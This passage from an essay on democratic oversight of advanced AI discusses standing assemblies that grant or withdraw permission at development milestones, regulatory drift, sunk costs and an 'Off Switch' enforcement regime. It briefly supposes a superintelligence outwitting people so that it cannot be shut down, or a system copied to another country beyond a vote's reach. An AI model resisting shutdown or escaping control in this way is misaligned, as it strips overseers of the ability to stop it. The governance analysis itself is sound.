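Members of a permanent body would have to give it a lot of time. Project Save the World would have them available online for several hours a week throughout the year. Members who grew tired of the subject might rely more and more on the staff's summaries, and people with demanding jobs or small children might refuse to serve. Bouricius would provide childcare and pay his review panel to work full time, which should help, though three years is still a long time to leave a career.

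Even attentive members might become too comfortable. If they had approved three milestones and nothing terrible had happened, the fourth would look safer, and to some extent that would be reasonable. But the safe record would come from systems that people could still monitor and switch off, so it would be much weaker evidence about the first system that could prevent them from doing so.

Conditions can also weaken gradually. One Project recounts how American broadcasters received the use of public airwaves in return for binding obligations to the public, and how lobbying removed every meaningful obligation over several decades. A developer could likewise ask for a small concession at each renewal. Rotation should make these concessions easier to resist because new members have no earlier votes to defend, as long as they are briefed on how the proposed conditions differ from the original ones,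 not just from last year's.

Money already spent creates another kind of pressure. South Korea's panel, for example, voted to finish two partly built reactors even though most members wanted less nuclear power. Participants in Edinburgh wanted governments to plan AI infrastructure over decades, citing fifty-year transport commitments as a benchmark. If a government had built data centres on that basis, a standing assembly that refused permission would seem to be wasting them. The money would be gone whatever the members decided, so they ought to compare only future costs and benefits, but many people find that hard.

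The law could require a vote before a company builds the computers for the next stage. It could also rule out compensation if permission lapses, so that investors would price in the risk of a refusal. That would discourage some investment in AI, including in systems Ruth would welcome.

### Withdrawing permission in practice

A vote to withdraw permission has no effect unless somebody can carry it out. Governments would need to monitor and evaluate advanced AI development and enforce restrictions on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the necessary technical, legal and institutional infrastructure an "Off Switch", and argues that people who disagree about whether to halt AI can still agree that humanity should be able to. If a country built this infrastructure only after its citizens had voted to stop, companies could continue for months or years in the meantime. The first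 permission should therefore depend on a successful rehearsal in which developers actually shut down their training runs.

An off switch also becomes less dependable as AI advances. People can stop a system they can outwit, but a superintelligence would by definition be better at outwitting people than anyone is. A vote to withdraw permission might therefore come too late once the system existed. Someone could also have copied the system to a country where the vote had no force.

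The power to withdraw consent is most valuable at the early milestones, when a mistaken permission can still be reversed. By the last milestone, members of a standing body would know far more than a single assembly that voted years earlier, and they could refuse permission without having to shut anything down. But if they gave it, later members might no longer be able to renew or withdraw consent.
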